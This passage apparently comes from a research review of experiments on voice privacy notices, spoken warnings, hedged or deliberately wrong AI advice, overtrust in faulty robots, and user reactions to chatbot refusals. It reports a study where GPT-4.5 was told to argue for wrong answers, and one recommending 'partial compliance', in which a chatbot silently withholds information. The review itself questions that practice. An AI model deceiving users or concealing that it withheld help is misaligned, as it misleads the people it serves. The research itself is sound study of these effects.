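Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, gave 343 people in the UK a request for personal data from an imaginary ride-hailing, fitness or recipe app, either as text or in a synthetic voice. The requests had three levels of intrusiveness. At the lowest, the app needed a few details and deleted them after use. At the middle, it asked for more sensitive data, such as a phone number, shared the data with European companies and kept it for six months. At the highest, it asked for data such as credit card details, shared it worldwide and kept it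 for ten years. Participants rated how likely they were to accept from 0 to 100.

People were less willing to accept the spoken request, but the difference was reliable only at the middle level (p = 0.042 after correcting for three comparisons). The lowest level showed a hint of the same difference, and the highest showed no sign of it. The voice doesn't seem to have made people better at judging the risk, because that should have reduced acceptance most for the worst request and least for the harmless one. People also did not reliably rate the spoken requests as more intrusive or harder to understand. Some said they wanted a written version or a link, and one said that an AI voice did not inspire confidence.

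Participants could replay the recording as often as they liked. Users would have to ask a live assistant to repeat itself, so the experiment may have understated the disadvantages of speech. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, current systems for spoken consent wait only eight seconds before sending the user to a phone app.

Their second experiment had 594 participants and used only speech. Each person heard the fitness app's request, which ended by asking them to choose "Decline" or "Accept". Some people heard one of those two words spoken 20% faster than normal. The researchers expected people to avoid the faster word because the slower one would stand out.

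| Ending of the request | Accepted, low intrusiveness | Accepted, medium | Accepted, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words at normal speed | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| "Decline" faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| "Accept" faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

Speeding up "Accept" was predicted to lower acceptance, but acceptance was higher than normal at two of the three levels. No difference was significant at any single level. When the researchers combined everyone who had heard a faster word, that group accepted somewhat more often than the control group (p = 0.047, odds about 1.5 times as high). They chose this comparison after seeing that both changes had shifted acceptance in the same direction, so it is weak evidence that uneven timing makes people more likely to accept.

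The possibility still deserves a proper test, because people may not notice such a change. Those who heard one of the two words spoken faster did not rate the words' speed as more important to their decision than the control group did. If the effect is real, a company could raise its consent rate without changing the wording of the request, and the change would not appear in a transcript.

Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, asked people which spoken privacy notices they would want for third-party apps on Amazon's Alexa. These apps can ask users for personal details in conversation without going through the formal permission system. After interviewing 21 Alexa users, the researchers designed 20 versions of a notice and showed recordings of them to 160 users of voice assistants. The voice and timing of the notice influenced preferences most. People generally preferred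 an interactive spoken notice in the default Alexa voice, given before the app asked for the information.

The preferred timing agrees with Wogalter and colleagues' advice to place a warning close to the hazard. The preferred voice is a more doubtful guide to design, because many users mistake third-party apps for Alexa's own features, and a different voice might make it more obvious that another company is asking. The study measured preferences, so it can't show which notice would lead people to keep a medical detail to themselves.

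### Staged hazards and repeated warnings

Participants in most of these experiments faced no real danger. Visual Expert, a website that criticises the use of such studies, argues that a controlled experiment makes people think about safety more than they normally would. It also argues that participants lose nothing by saying they would comply, whereas complying in daily life takes effort or gives a worse result.

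That criticism applies most to studies of intentions. Bickmore's participants could say they would call a doctor without having to find one who was available. Wogalter and Young's participants at least had to put on the mask, and people in a mall had to walk around a wet floor. But both actions take little effort, and participants in a laboratory have the equipment within reach and no deadline to meet.

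Most of the experiments also measured how people responded to a new warning. In *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, Conzola describes a consistent finding that people familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. How familiar people feel with a product is only loosely related to how much experience they have with it. Someone who has discussed a chemical with an assistant several times might therefore feel they know it well without ever having handled it. When warnings are frequent, spoken ones may lose their effect faster than printed ones, because people can't skip over them. Wogalter and colleagues caution that sound is annoying for the same reason it is hard to miss, especially when false alarms are common.

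### Warnings in the middle of a conversation

Voice's advantage in getting attention should carry over to assistants when the person is looking elsewhere. Someone already listening to the assistant gains less, because the warning is spoken like everything around it. In a long spoken answer, a warning could be harder to pick out than one in bold type on a page. Hwang, Oza and colleagues (2023), who watched twelve people cook at home with a voice assistant, say that such assistants mostly guide complex tasks by reading written instructions aloud. An assistant that does this may give the warning too early, while the person is still busy with another step.

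Experiments on printed instructions have had mixed results on whether a warning should go before the instructions or among them. The case for giving it just before the dangerous step is stronger in speech, because the listener can't look back at an earlier warning.

Combining voice and print should also work for AI assistants, since it depends more on how people hear, read and remember than on who is speaking. This supports the compromise of saying "stop" aloud and showing the explanation on a screen. Without a screen, an assistant could say the short warning first and then offer to explain.

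The findings about effort are the most likely to apply to AI assistants, because they depend on the hazard and not on how the warning is delivered. Unlike a recording or a sign on a broken door, an assistant can also make a warning easier to follow by suggesting an alternative, such as a cleaner that is safe to use with the one already in the bucket.

People can only obey or ignore a recorded warning, but they can reply to an assistant. Someone who doubts the assistant's warning can ask why, and may be convinced by a good reason, or can insist that they have mixed the products before and press the assistant to withdraw the warning. The experiments with recordings can't show which response is more common, or whether people argue more with a voice than with text.

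The experiments also don't show whether a voice helps people tell true warnings from false ones. An extended version of the driving experiment could test this by recording how many drivers change lanes after each false alert. If the voice made drivers move over faster for real ambulances but no more often for false alerts, it would have improved their judgement as well as their speed.

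## Experiments on uncertain, wrong and corrected advice

Experiments on AI advice include wrong messages more often than experiments on warnings do, because a system that answers many questions can give both right and wrong answers in one session. Researchers can then measure how often people accept right advice (*a*) and wrong advice (*b*). The most complete measurements come from studies of text advice. Studies of voices and robots have usually recorded only part of the comparison.

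### Written admissions of doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and attributed to an invented search engine. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw answers with no hedges. For the other two, half the answers included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

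The group with first-person hedges agreed with the search engine less often than the group with no hedges (74.8% versus 80.9%) and answered correctly more often (72.8% versus 63.9%). Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but neither change was statistically significant. People who never saw the search engine were correct most often (74.2%).

Kim and colleagues also analysed the right and wrong answers separately. Because the questions had only two options, their results convert directly into *a* and *b*. For the group without the search engine, "agreement" means people reached the same answer independently.

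| What people saw | Agreed with right answers (*a*) | Agreed with wrong answers (*b*) | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search engine | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |
| Search engine that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
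| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

First-person hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People who saw them agreed with about half the wrong answers, compared with two-thirds for people who saw no hedges. Both groups agreed with the right answers about equally often, so the hedges seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This evidence is provisional because the analysis was exploratory and only four of the questions had wrong answers.

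Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges still helped, probably because doubt prompted people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Spoken answers are harder to check, so a spoken hedge may lose much of this benefit.

Hedging also makes people doubt right answers, which matters more when the system is usually right. A first-person hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by 8.4 points and with right ones by 3.0. If *q* is the share of answers that are right, hedging every answer increases the rate of correct responses only when (1 − *q*) × 8.4 is greater than *q* × 3.0, or when *q* is below about 74%. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement by 15.2 and 11.7 points respectively, so the threshold is about 57%. If people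 respond as they did here, and agreeing with a wrong answer is as bad as not agreeing with a right one, a tool that is right 95% of the time should hedge only the answers there is reason to doubt.

Kim and colleagues describe a related experiment by Radensky and colleagues on a conversational music recommender. In that experiment, accurate statements of confidence increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, but some people still relied on the recommender too little.

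Companies may have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they are more effective. People who saw them were less inclined to use the search engine again (2.91 on a 5-point scale) than people who saw impersonal hedges (3.36) or none (3.25). Users may also misinterpret hedges. When Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges what the hedges meant, 102 said that the system could not answer the question properly. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, and people who believe that have less reason to check the answer.

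### Assistants that are consistently wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them by text with an "advisor", which was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. Depending on the student's group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation, unlike Kim's participants, who never found out which answers were wrong.

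Students initially relied heavily on the assistant, even though the first four conversations were about questions they were very confident about. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with a student in the first conversation, the student abandoned a correct answer 56% of the time. By the fourth conversation, this had fallen to 35%.

In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. The assistant that had been wrong four times in a row now persuaded students to switch answers 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that a student would have switched anyway as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence averaged 0.21, so this estimate is about 40%, clearly below the assistant's 61%.

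Students had noticed the errors. On a 7-point scale of how often the advisor was wrong, they gave the always-wrong assistant 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0. They were less sure why the always-wrong assistant made errors, and considered honest mistakes about as likely as an instruction to mislead them.

In the fifth conversation, students adopted the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that students could tell good arguments from bad ones. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

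Across the experiments, students who received the feedback followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%, compared with 38% and 48% for students who didn't receive it. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Most users are closer to the students who received no feedback, because people often ask an AI about things they don't know and may not find out for months whether its career or financial advice was good.

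The third experiment compared written conversations with the assistant to fixed written hints that stated its answer. Conversations were considerably more persuasive. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in conversations, and only among people who had been very confident in their original answer. Being able to argue with an assistant may therefore help people who know the subject well to reject bad advice, while making everyone else easier to persuade.

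### Adding a voice to an answer

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested the effect of adding a voice to written answers in an online experiment. The 2,165 participants asked an imitation language model 20 set questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate.

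Both groups received the same answers, so the voice made them more believable without making them more reliable. However, it did not change how trustworthy people rated the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The gain in rated accuracy was also smaller for medications and careers than for other topics. With more than 43,000 ratings, the experiment could detect very small differences, so the strong statistical evidence for an effect does not mean the effect was large.

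The experiment did not test whether people noticed errors, so it measured neither *a* nor *b*. Participants who heard the voice could also read the answer, so the results may not apply to a smart speaker.

Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, measured decisions as well as ratings. They asked people to decide whether to salt the roads for each of 12 evenings, using forecasts that gave a range of possible temperatures. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. The analysis included 218 people, who got the forecast as a graph, a written paragraph or the same paragraph spoken in one of six synthetic voices. People who read or heard the paragraph also saw the graph without its temperature axis.

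People who heard the forecast made fewer rational decisions than expected, while those who read it made more. Listeners more often left the roads unsalted when freezing was likely, and more often salted them when it was not. In terms of warnings, they ignored more real hazards and acted on more false ones, so *a* fell and *b* rose. They were worse at telling real hazards from false ones, which is a different problem from a voice that persuades people more.

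The average temperature at which people switched between salting and not salting was similar for all three forms, which also suggests that speech made decisions less consistent rather than generally more or less cautious. Listeners had to remember several numbers from a recording of about 30 seconds, and 69% typically played it only once. A few wrote the numbers down. The reported evidence for a difference in decisions is strong (p = 0.003), but the test probably overstates it because it treats decisions as independent when each person made 12.

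Listeners were also more confident in their decisions than readers (85.5 versus 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100), but they did not rate the forecast as significantly more trustworthy. An earlier experiment by the same group had found higher trust in speech, but it used speech without a graph. Some participants in the later experiment found its graph, which had no axis, confusing.

A pilot study by Shi and Xue (2026), *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, points in the same direction. People who used voice to work with a generative AI on rule-governed tasks produced significantly worse work. Voice also tended to widen the gap between how much people trusted the AI and how much trust it deserved, but not statistically significantly. Shi and Xue suggest that speaking is so easy that people feel they have thought a task through when they have not. Voice users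 also gave the AI more fragmented instructions, which could explain the poorer work regardless of what they thought of its answers. Expertise seemed to reduce these problems, though again not significantly.

### The sound of doubt

A spoken hedge can express doubt through its tone as well as its words. Stokes and colleagues played hedging words at 65% of normal speed and slightly lowered their pitch. Because every listener heard both the hesitant words and the hesitant tone, the experiment can't separate their effects.

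Studies that vary the delivery separately have mixed results. Chaiken found no significant difference between confident and hesitant delivery, but Stokes and colleagues describe work by Pias and colleagues in which pitch and speed did affect how persuasive a voice was. Women's voices were most persuasive when slow and high-pitched, and men's when fast and low-pitched. Stokes and colleagues also describe an investment game by Knight and colleagues in which the type of voice did not significantly affect how much people invested, and players responded to their partner's behaviour instead. This is encouraging for calibration, but the players could observe what their partner did, which someone asking a medical question usually can't.

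In the road-salting experiment, people were slightly more confident in their decisions after hearing a higher-pitched voice, but pitch did not reliably affect how good those decisions were. An exploratory analysis found that people trusted forecasts less when they were read in Indian and Kenyan accents. Neither pitch nor accent affects whether a forecast is right, so calibration would get worse if they influenced whether people accept it.

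To separate the effect of words from that of tone, researchers could record "I'm not sure, but it seems safe" and "It's safe" in both an assured and a hesitant voice, and pair each recording with right and wrong answers. If the assured voice cancelled the effect of the hedge, a speech model's answer could be properly hedged in the transcript and still mislead listeners. Listeners could also distrust a sound answer if they mistook a slow connection for doubt.

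### Following a robot that has failed

The best-known experiment on overreliance on robots used a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, guide 26 people to a meeting room. Half of them saw it perform badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot's mistakes included leading people into the wrong room and driving in a circle twice.

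While each person sat reading in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the person opened the door, the robot pointed them toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 people followed the robot's directions.

Following the robot was not necessarily a mistake, because there was an exit where it pointed. A smaller follow-up study provides clearer evidence of overreliance, because the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner and colleagues, 2018) gives figures that appear to combine the main experiment with the follow-ups. All 13 people who had not seen the robot fail followed it, as did 27 of the 29 who had, counting those who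 simply stood beside it.

The same team had expected failures to matter because they had mattered in virtual buildings. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants chose whether to use a robot guide in each of two mazes. In the first maze, the robot led them straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place. Participants were either offered a bonus for a quick exit or told to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they got out in time.

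In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner later tested 480 people in a virtual office. A robot first guided each person to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. In the emergency that followed, the robot either led them toward an exit or pointed them to the next robot in a chain. For half the participants, a crowd ran the other way.

| Experiment | Followed or chose a robot that had performed well | Followed or chose a robot that had failed |
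|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze with a cash bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Virtual maze, imagined emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Virtual office, robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Virtual office, robot leads, crowd goes the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Virtual office, robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Virtual office, robots point, crowd goes the other way | 2% | 3% |
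| Staged fire, main experiment | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The staged fire is an outlier. Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail, so the true share who would follow it after a failure could be as low as about 75%. That is still well above the 52% in the virtual emergency, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The type of failure doesn't explain it either. Wagner and colleagues describe another simulation in which the robot took a detour to a meeting room before a surprise emergency, as in the real building, and people became much less willing to follow it.

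In the maze with a bonus, people's behaviour did not closely match their trust. Of the 42 people who used the robot again after it failed, 20 did not say they trusted it. Many of those 20 were curious, and a couple thought following the robot was better than finding the way alone. Behaviour matched trust more closely in the imagined emergency. The emergency also made people more cautious from the start, and 70% chose the robot for the first maze, compared with 85% with the bonus.

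The virtual office experiment shows that how a robot guides people can matter more than its record. Without a crowd, a robot that led people instead of pointing raised the share who followed by 48 percentage points when it had performed well and by 41 points when it had failed. Leading mostly increased acceptance and did little to help people take the robot's record into account. The record mattered more when people could follow a crowd instead. A past mistake then reduced the share who followed the leading robot by 33 points, compared with 15 points without a crowd, though the 15-point drop could be due to chance.

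The robot in the staged fire also pointed, and everyone in the main experiment followed it. In the virtual office, pointing robots persuaded only about a quarter of people, even without a crowd. A physical body may explain some of this gap, but the people in the building also had smoke in front of them and researchers nearby, while the online participants sat safely at a computer. The two groups also differed in makeup, since most of the volunteers in the building were students.

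### Other explanations for the staged fire

People may have been trusting the researchers instead of the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had told participants they were also testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. Participants might therefore have seen a wrong turn as part of the test and assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. But in some follow-up trials, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and most of them still followed it or stayed with it.

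The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on the robot's side may also have given it authority, and it was brightly lit during the fire. A person could reasonably conclude that a machine built for emergencies might be good at finding exits even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Comparing it with a plain robot that gave the same directions would have helped to test this.

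Some participants doubted that the fire was real. According to Wagner and colleagues, several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Anyone who thought the fire was staged risked little by following the robot. But this doubt can't fully explain why people followed it, because they did so whether or not they found the situation realistic.

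Many people also failed to notice the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. They may not have realised they had a choice, in which case they were not weighing the robot's record. This is a serious possibility for any embodied assistant, since the movement and lights that help people notice good advice could also distract them from evidence that other advice is bad. In the virtual mazes, by contrast, the program asked people whether they wanted the robot, which reminded them they could refuse.

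The experiment shows that people will follow a robot they have seen fail, but not that its body was the reason, because the experiment did not compare the robot with an arrow on the wall or a voice over a loudspeaker. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also kept following an assistant they knew was often wrong, and it had no body or voice.

### Odd requests and locked doors

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested how people respond to a robot's mistakes in a non-emergency setting. Participants met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made several unusual requests. The faults changed how participants perceived the robot, but according to Robinette and colleagues, they still carried out the requests.

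This makes panic a less likely explanation for why people follow faulty robots, although politeness and obedience to the researchers remain possible. The experiment also measured cooperation rather than belief, and someone might do what a faulty robot asks to be helpful, or to see what happens, without believing what it says about a hazard.

In a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues, a robot waited outside the locked doors of a student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in, which they had reason to refuse. Wagner and colleagues report that groups admitted the robot about 70% of the time, and that people on their own admitted it about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. These figures don't isolate the effect of the disguise, because the first is for groups and the second is for individuals.

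Fifteen people identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway, so helping people recognise bad requests may not be enough to stop them from complying. The dormitory experiment is a useful check on the staged fire experiment because it took place outside the laboratory, with people who had not volunteered to follow a researcher's instructions. But like the staged fire experiment, it did not test the same request in another form, such as over an intercom.

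### Correcting a person's answer

The first conversation in Jones and colleagues' experiment gives a text baseline for how often users accept corrections, because students had answered confidently and did not yet know the assistant's record. When the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 61% if it was wrong. The gap suggests that students could partly tell right corrections from wrong ones, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.083). With feedback, the always-right assistant's success in correcting students rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth.

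Some research on corrections measures only whether people abandon a false belief. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Testing whether people can tell good corrections from bad ones would also require the model to argue against true beliefs. Jones and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models were better than people at persuading others of both true and false statements. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time, although both communicated only by text.

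None of the voice experiments described here had a system contradict an answer someone had already given. The closest robot experiment had Pepper make suggestions after people had answered a puzzle. But the reported results don't separate the influence of right suggestions from that of wrong ones, so they can't show whether a robot's corrections improve judgement. A spoken correction could also embarrass someone in front of others and lead them to defend a wrong answer they would have quietly changed after reading a message.

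In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested whether a robot that had made an error in a simulated office evacuation could regain trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving people additional reasons to trust it. These approaches worked when the robot used them as it asked people to follow it again, but not immediately after the mistake. Stokes and colleagues cite a finding by Hu and Pan that users were more forgiving of an AI service's failure when it reported the error in an informal, "cute" style than in a formal one.

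A robot that apologises at the right moment could regain people's trust while still giving bad directions, because neither an apology nor a cute message is evidence that anyone has fixed the fault. Additional reasons could help people judge how much to trust the robot if they were true and relevant, for example if the robot had got lost because of an outdated map and had since received a new one.

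## Trials with language models that write, speak or show a face

A language model can refuse to answer, instead of hedging, when it might be wrong, and it can refuse requests that look harmful. In trials with current models, people gave both kinds of refusal low ratings. Most of these trials used text, and most recorded how people felt about a refusal, not what they did next.

### Refusals compared with false answers

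Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people in the United States to rate an AI's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses in advance. Each was a true answer, a believable false answer with important details changed, or a refusal. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four. The refusals either stood alone ("I'm unable to answer that question") or added that the AI had found too little or conflicting information.

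Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Every group that saw refusals was more satisfied with the false answers. People also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones (about 3.1 versus 3.9 out of 5), so they had some sense that something was wrong. But 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought the false answers might be right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

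The wording of the satisfaction question may also have lowered the ratings for refusals, because it asked about "the AI's answer" when the AI had not given one. Participants had not chosen the questions put to the AI, and they lost nothing by believing a false answer. At the end of the session, they rated whether they would prefer some answer from an AI to none. The average was 3.0, which suggests no strong preference.

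Adding a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points among people who saw two refusals, but by only 0.18 points among those who saw four, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues infer that explanations can't make up for frequent refusals. Repetition could also explain the result, because the AI had only two reasons to give, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice in almost the same words. A specific reason for each refusal might have kept more of the benefit.

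The dissatisfaction did not spread to the rest of the session. People who saw two explained refusals gave the 18 responses an average satisfaction rating of 3.21, compared with 3.38 for people who saw none. The refusals' own low ratings explain nearly all of this difference, since 16 responses rated 3.38 and two rated 1.91 average about 3.22. The five groups' overall ratings of the system, for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, did not differ significantly. A few refusals therefore seem to annoy people without making them think much less of the system.

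People rated the answers from the refusing systems as no more accurate than those from the system that always answered, even though an occasional refusal could suggest that an AI answers only when it has good grounds. The answers were in fact equally accurate, since exactly half were false in every group. If a system that usually gets nine of 18 questions wrong withheld four of its wrong answers, it would be right in nine of the remaining 14, or 64%. Testing whether people would notice that improvement would require an experiment in which the AI refused the questions it was likely to get wrong.

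The experiment also measured participants' need for cognitive closure, the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating the accuracy of the two only 0.72 points apart, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. A company that reduced refusals to please the users who disliked them most would therefore expose those users to false answers that they are less able to spot.

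### Voting against a refusal

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals of prompts that people had written themselves. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a smaller language model to apply the same labels, and used it to label the responses in 49,938 comparisons. The smaller model was right 88% of the time on responses it had not been trained on.

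An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morality, and a technical refusal cites a limit such as no access to current prices. Pasch used the term "disclaimers" for responses that mentioned one of these concerns but still attempted the task.

| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
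| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. This fits politeness theory, since an ethical refusal implies that the user should not have asked, while a technical one blames the machine. But the two kinds of refusal responded to different prompts. If one model refuses to quote today's gold price, the competing model may be unable to quote it either, but if one refuses to write a crude joke, the other may write it.

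Ethical disclaimers are the closest thing to a warning in these votes. In one of Pasch's examples, a model says that it does not encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas the user requested. Such answers did about as well as ordinary ones, so users apparently did not mind a caution if they also got what they wanted. This comparison may overstate how well disclaimers do, because a prompt that makes one model cautious may make the other refuse, and refusals are easy to beat. The votes also don't measure whether users took the caution seriously, since a gambler could vote for the formulas and ignore the advice.

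Users judged ethical refusals less harshly when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as when it involved something illegal. This is some evidence that people distinguish justified refusals from needless ones. Detailed refusals tailored to the request also did better than generic ones. However, models that write more detailed refusals may differ in other ways, and Pasch notes that people tend to favour longer responses in such comparisons anyway.

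Users may vote against a refusal they would have accepted. Someone who asks how to pick a lock may vote for the model that explained it, but might have given up if both models had refused. Pasch used only single-prompt exchanges, partly to exclude attempts to get around a model's restrictions, so the analysis can't show how often people asked again.

### Reasons, redirection and vague answers

In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), Wester and colleagues compared several ways of refusing the same request. According to Nahar and colleagues, people found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones.

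Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of those styles. Each of the 480 participants read eight requests, along with an innocent or harmful motive for each. For example, a person asking for interesting experiments with household chemicals was either a science teacher planning a lesson or someone trying to create dangerous reactions at home. For half the participants, the chatbots answered the innocent requests in full and withheld help with the harmful ones. For the other half, they did the reverse.

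Besides full answers, there were four types of response, all written in advance by GPT-4o. In a direct refusal, the chatbot said only that it couldn't help, while in an explained refusal it gave a reason. In a redirection, it declined but offered related information. In "partial compliance", it discussed the topic in general terms, left out anything the user could act on, and did not say it had left anything out.

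The table gives average ratings on 7-point scales, calculated from the paper's regression results. For frustration, a lower rating is better.

| Response | Satisfaction, innocent motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Frustration, both motives | Transparency, both motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
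| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

People liked partial compliance far more than any open refusal, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as the best way to protect users without frustrating them. Explaining a refusal also helped, especially with transparency, but people were still much less satisfied with an explained refusal than with a vague answer.

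The paper also reports that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with innocent ones. But the averages in its table show that people disliked direct and explained refusals more when their request was innocent. The discrepancy comes from the regression, which has separate terms for the motive, the response type, their combination, and whether the chatbot had withheld help from the right request. The other terms fully determine the last one, so none of the overlapping terms means much alone. Adding them together gives the average for each group, which shows the same pattern as the table.

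On this reading, people's ratings of open refusals partly reflected whether the refusal was justified. Vague, partly compliant answers caused much less irritation, but satisfaction with them was 4.1 whether the user's motive was innocent or harmful, so those ratings did not reflect whether the decision was right. The effect of justification on ratings of open refusals may be smaller than it looks, because participants whose innocent requests were refused also saw the chatbots answer harmful requests in full, which could have made the refusals seem more unfair.

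A chatbot that partially complies withholds information without saying that it won't help. Participants rated partial compliance only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, while they rated direct refusals 4.2 points less compliant. Many of them may not have realised that the chatbot had withheld anything, in which case they couldn't have accepted or rejected its refusal. They also rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, although the chatbot hid what it was doing. The science teacher might mistake a vague answer about household chemicals for a complete one, and so might not look elsewhere for the missing safety details.

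The requests sounded harmless, and one was only about the benefits of a balanced diet. Almost any refusal to answer it would seem strange, even to someone pretending to plan a misleading diet advertisement. The findings therefore apply more to ambiguous requests than to openly dangerous ones. They also depend on participants having played their assigned roles, which the researchers could not check.

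Models usually make it clear that they are refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classified 90% of models' refusals as explicit and found no hedging in any of them. Only about 3% were delayed by an explanation or excuse, and roughly half the models apologised little or not at all. Users might prefer a softer manner, but after a clear refusal they at least know that they need to drop the request or find help elsewhere.

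### Refusals in conversations about mental health

A refusal may feel different to someone who has been confiding in the chatbot for weeks. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used language models for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users.

Survey participants rated refusals from news reports and Reddit on a 7-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, but with 53 people, the difference was too small to establish that the groups really disagreed. Together, the two groups rated long-term effects (4.1) better than short-term ones (3.5). The cases came mostly from people with bad experiences to share, so these ratings don't show how harmful refusals usually are.

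One of the users interviewed felt angry and sad when ChatGPT refused to continue a conversation and told him to seek help. Looking back, he thought it "did the right thing". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow. A satisfaction rating taken straight after the refusal would not have shown his later approval. Other users found such advice useless or worse. One woman avoided crisis lines because she feared a call could bring the police to her door, and another user felt "infantilized" by a suggestion to see a doctor.

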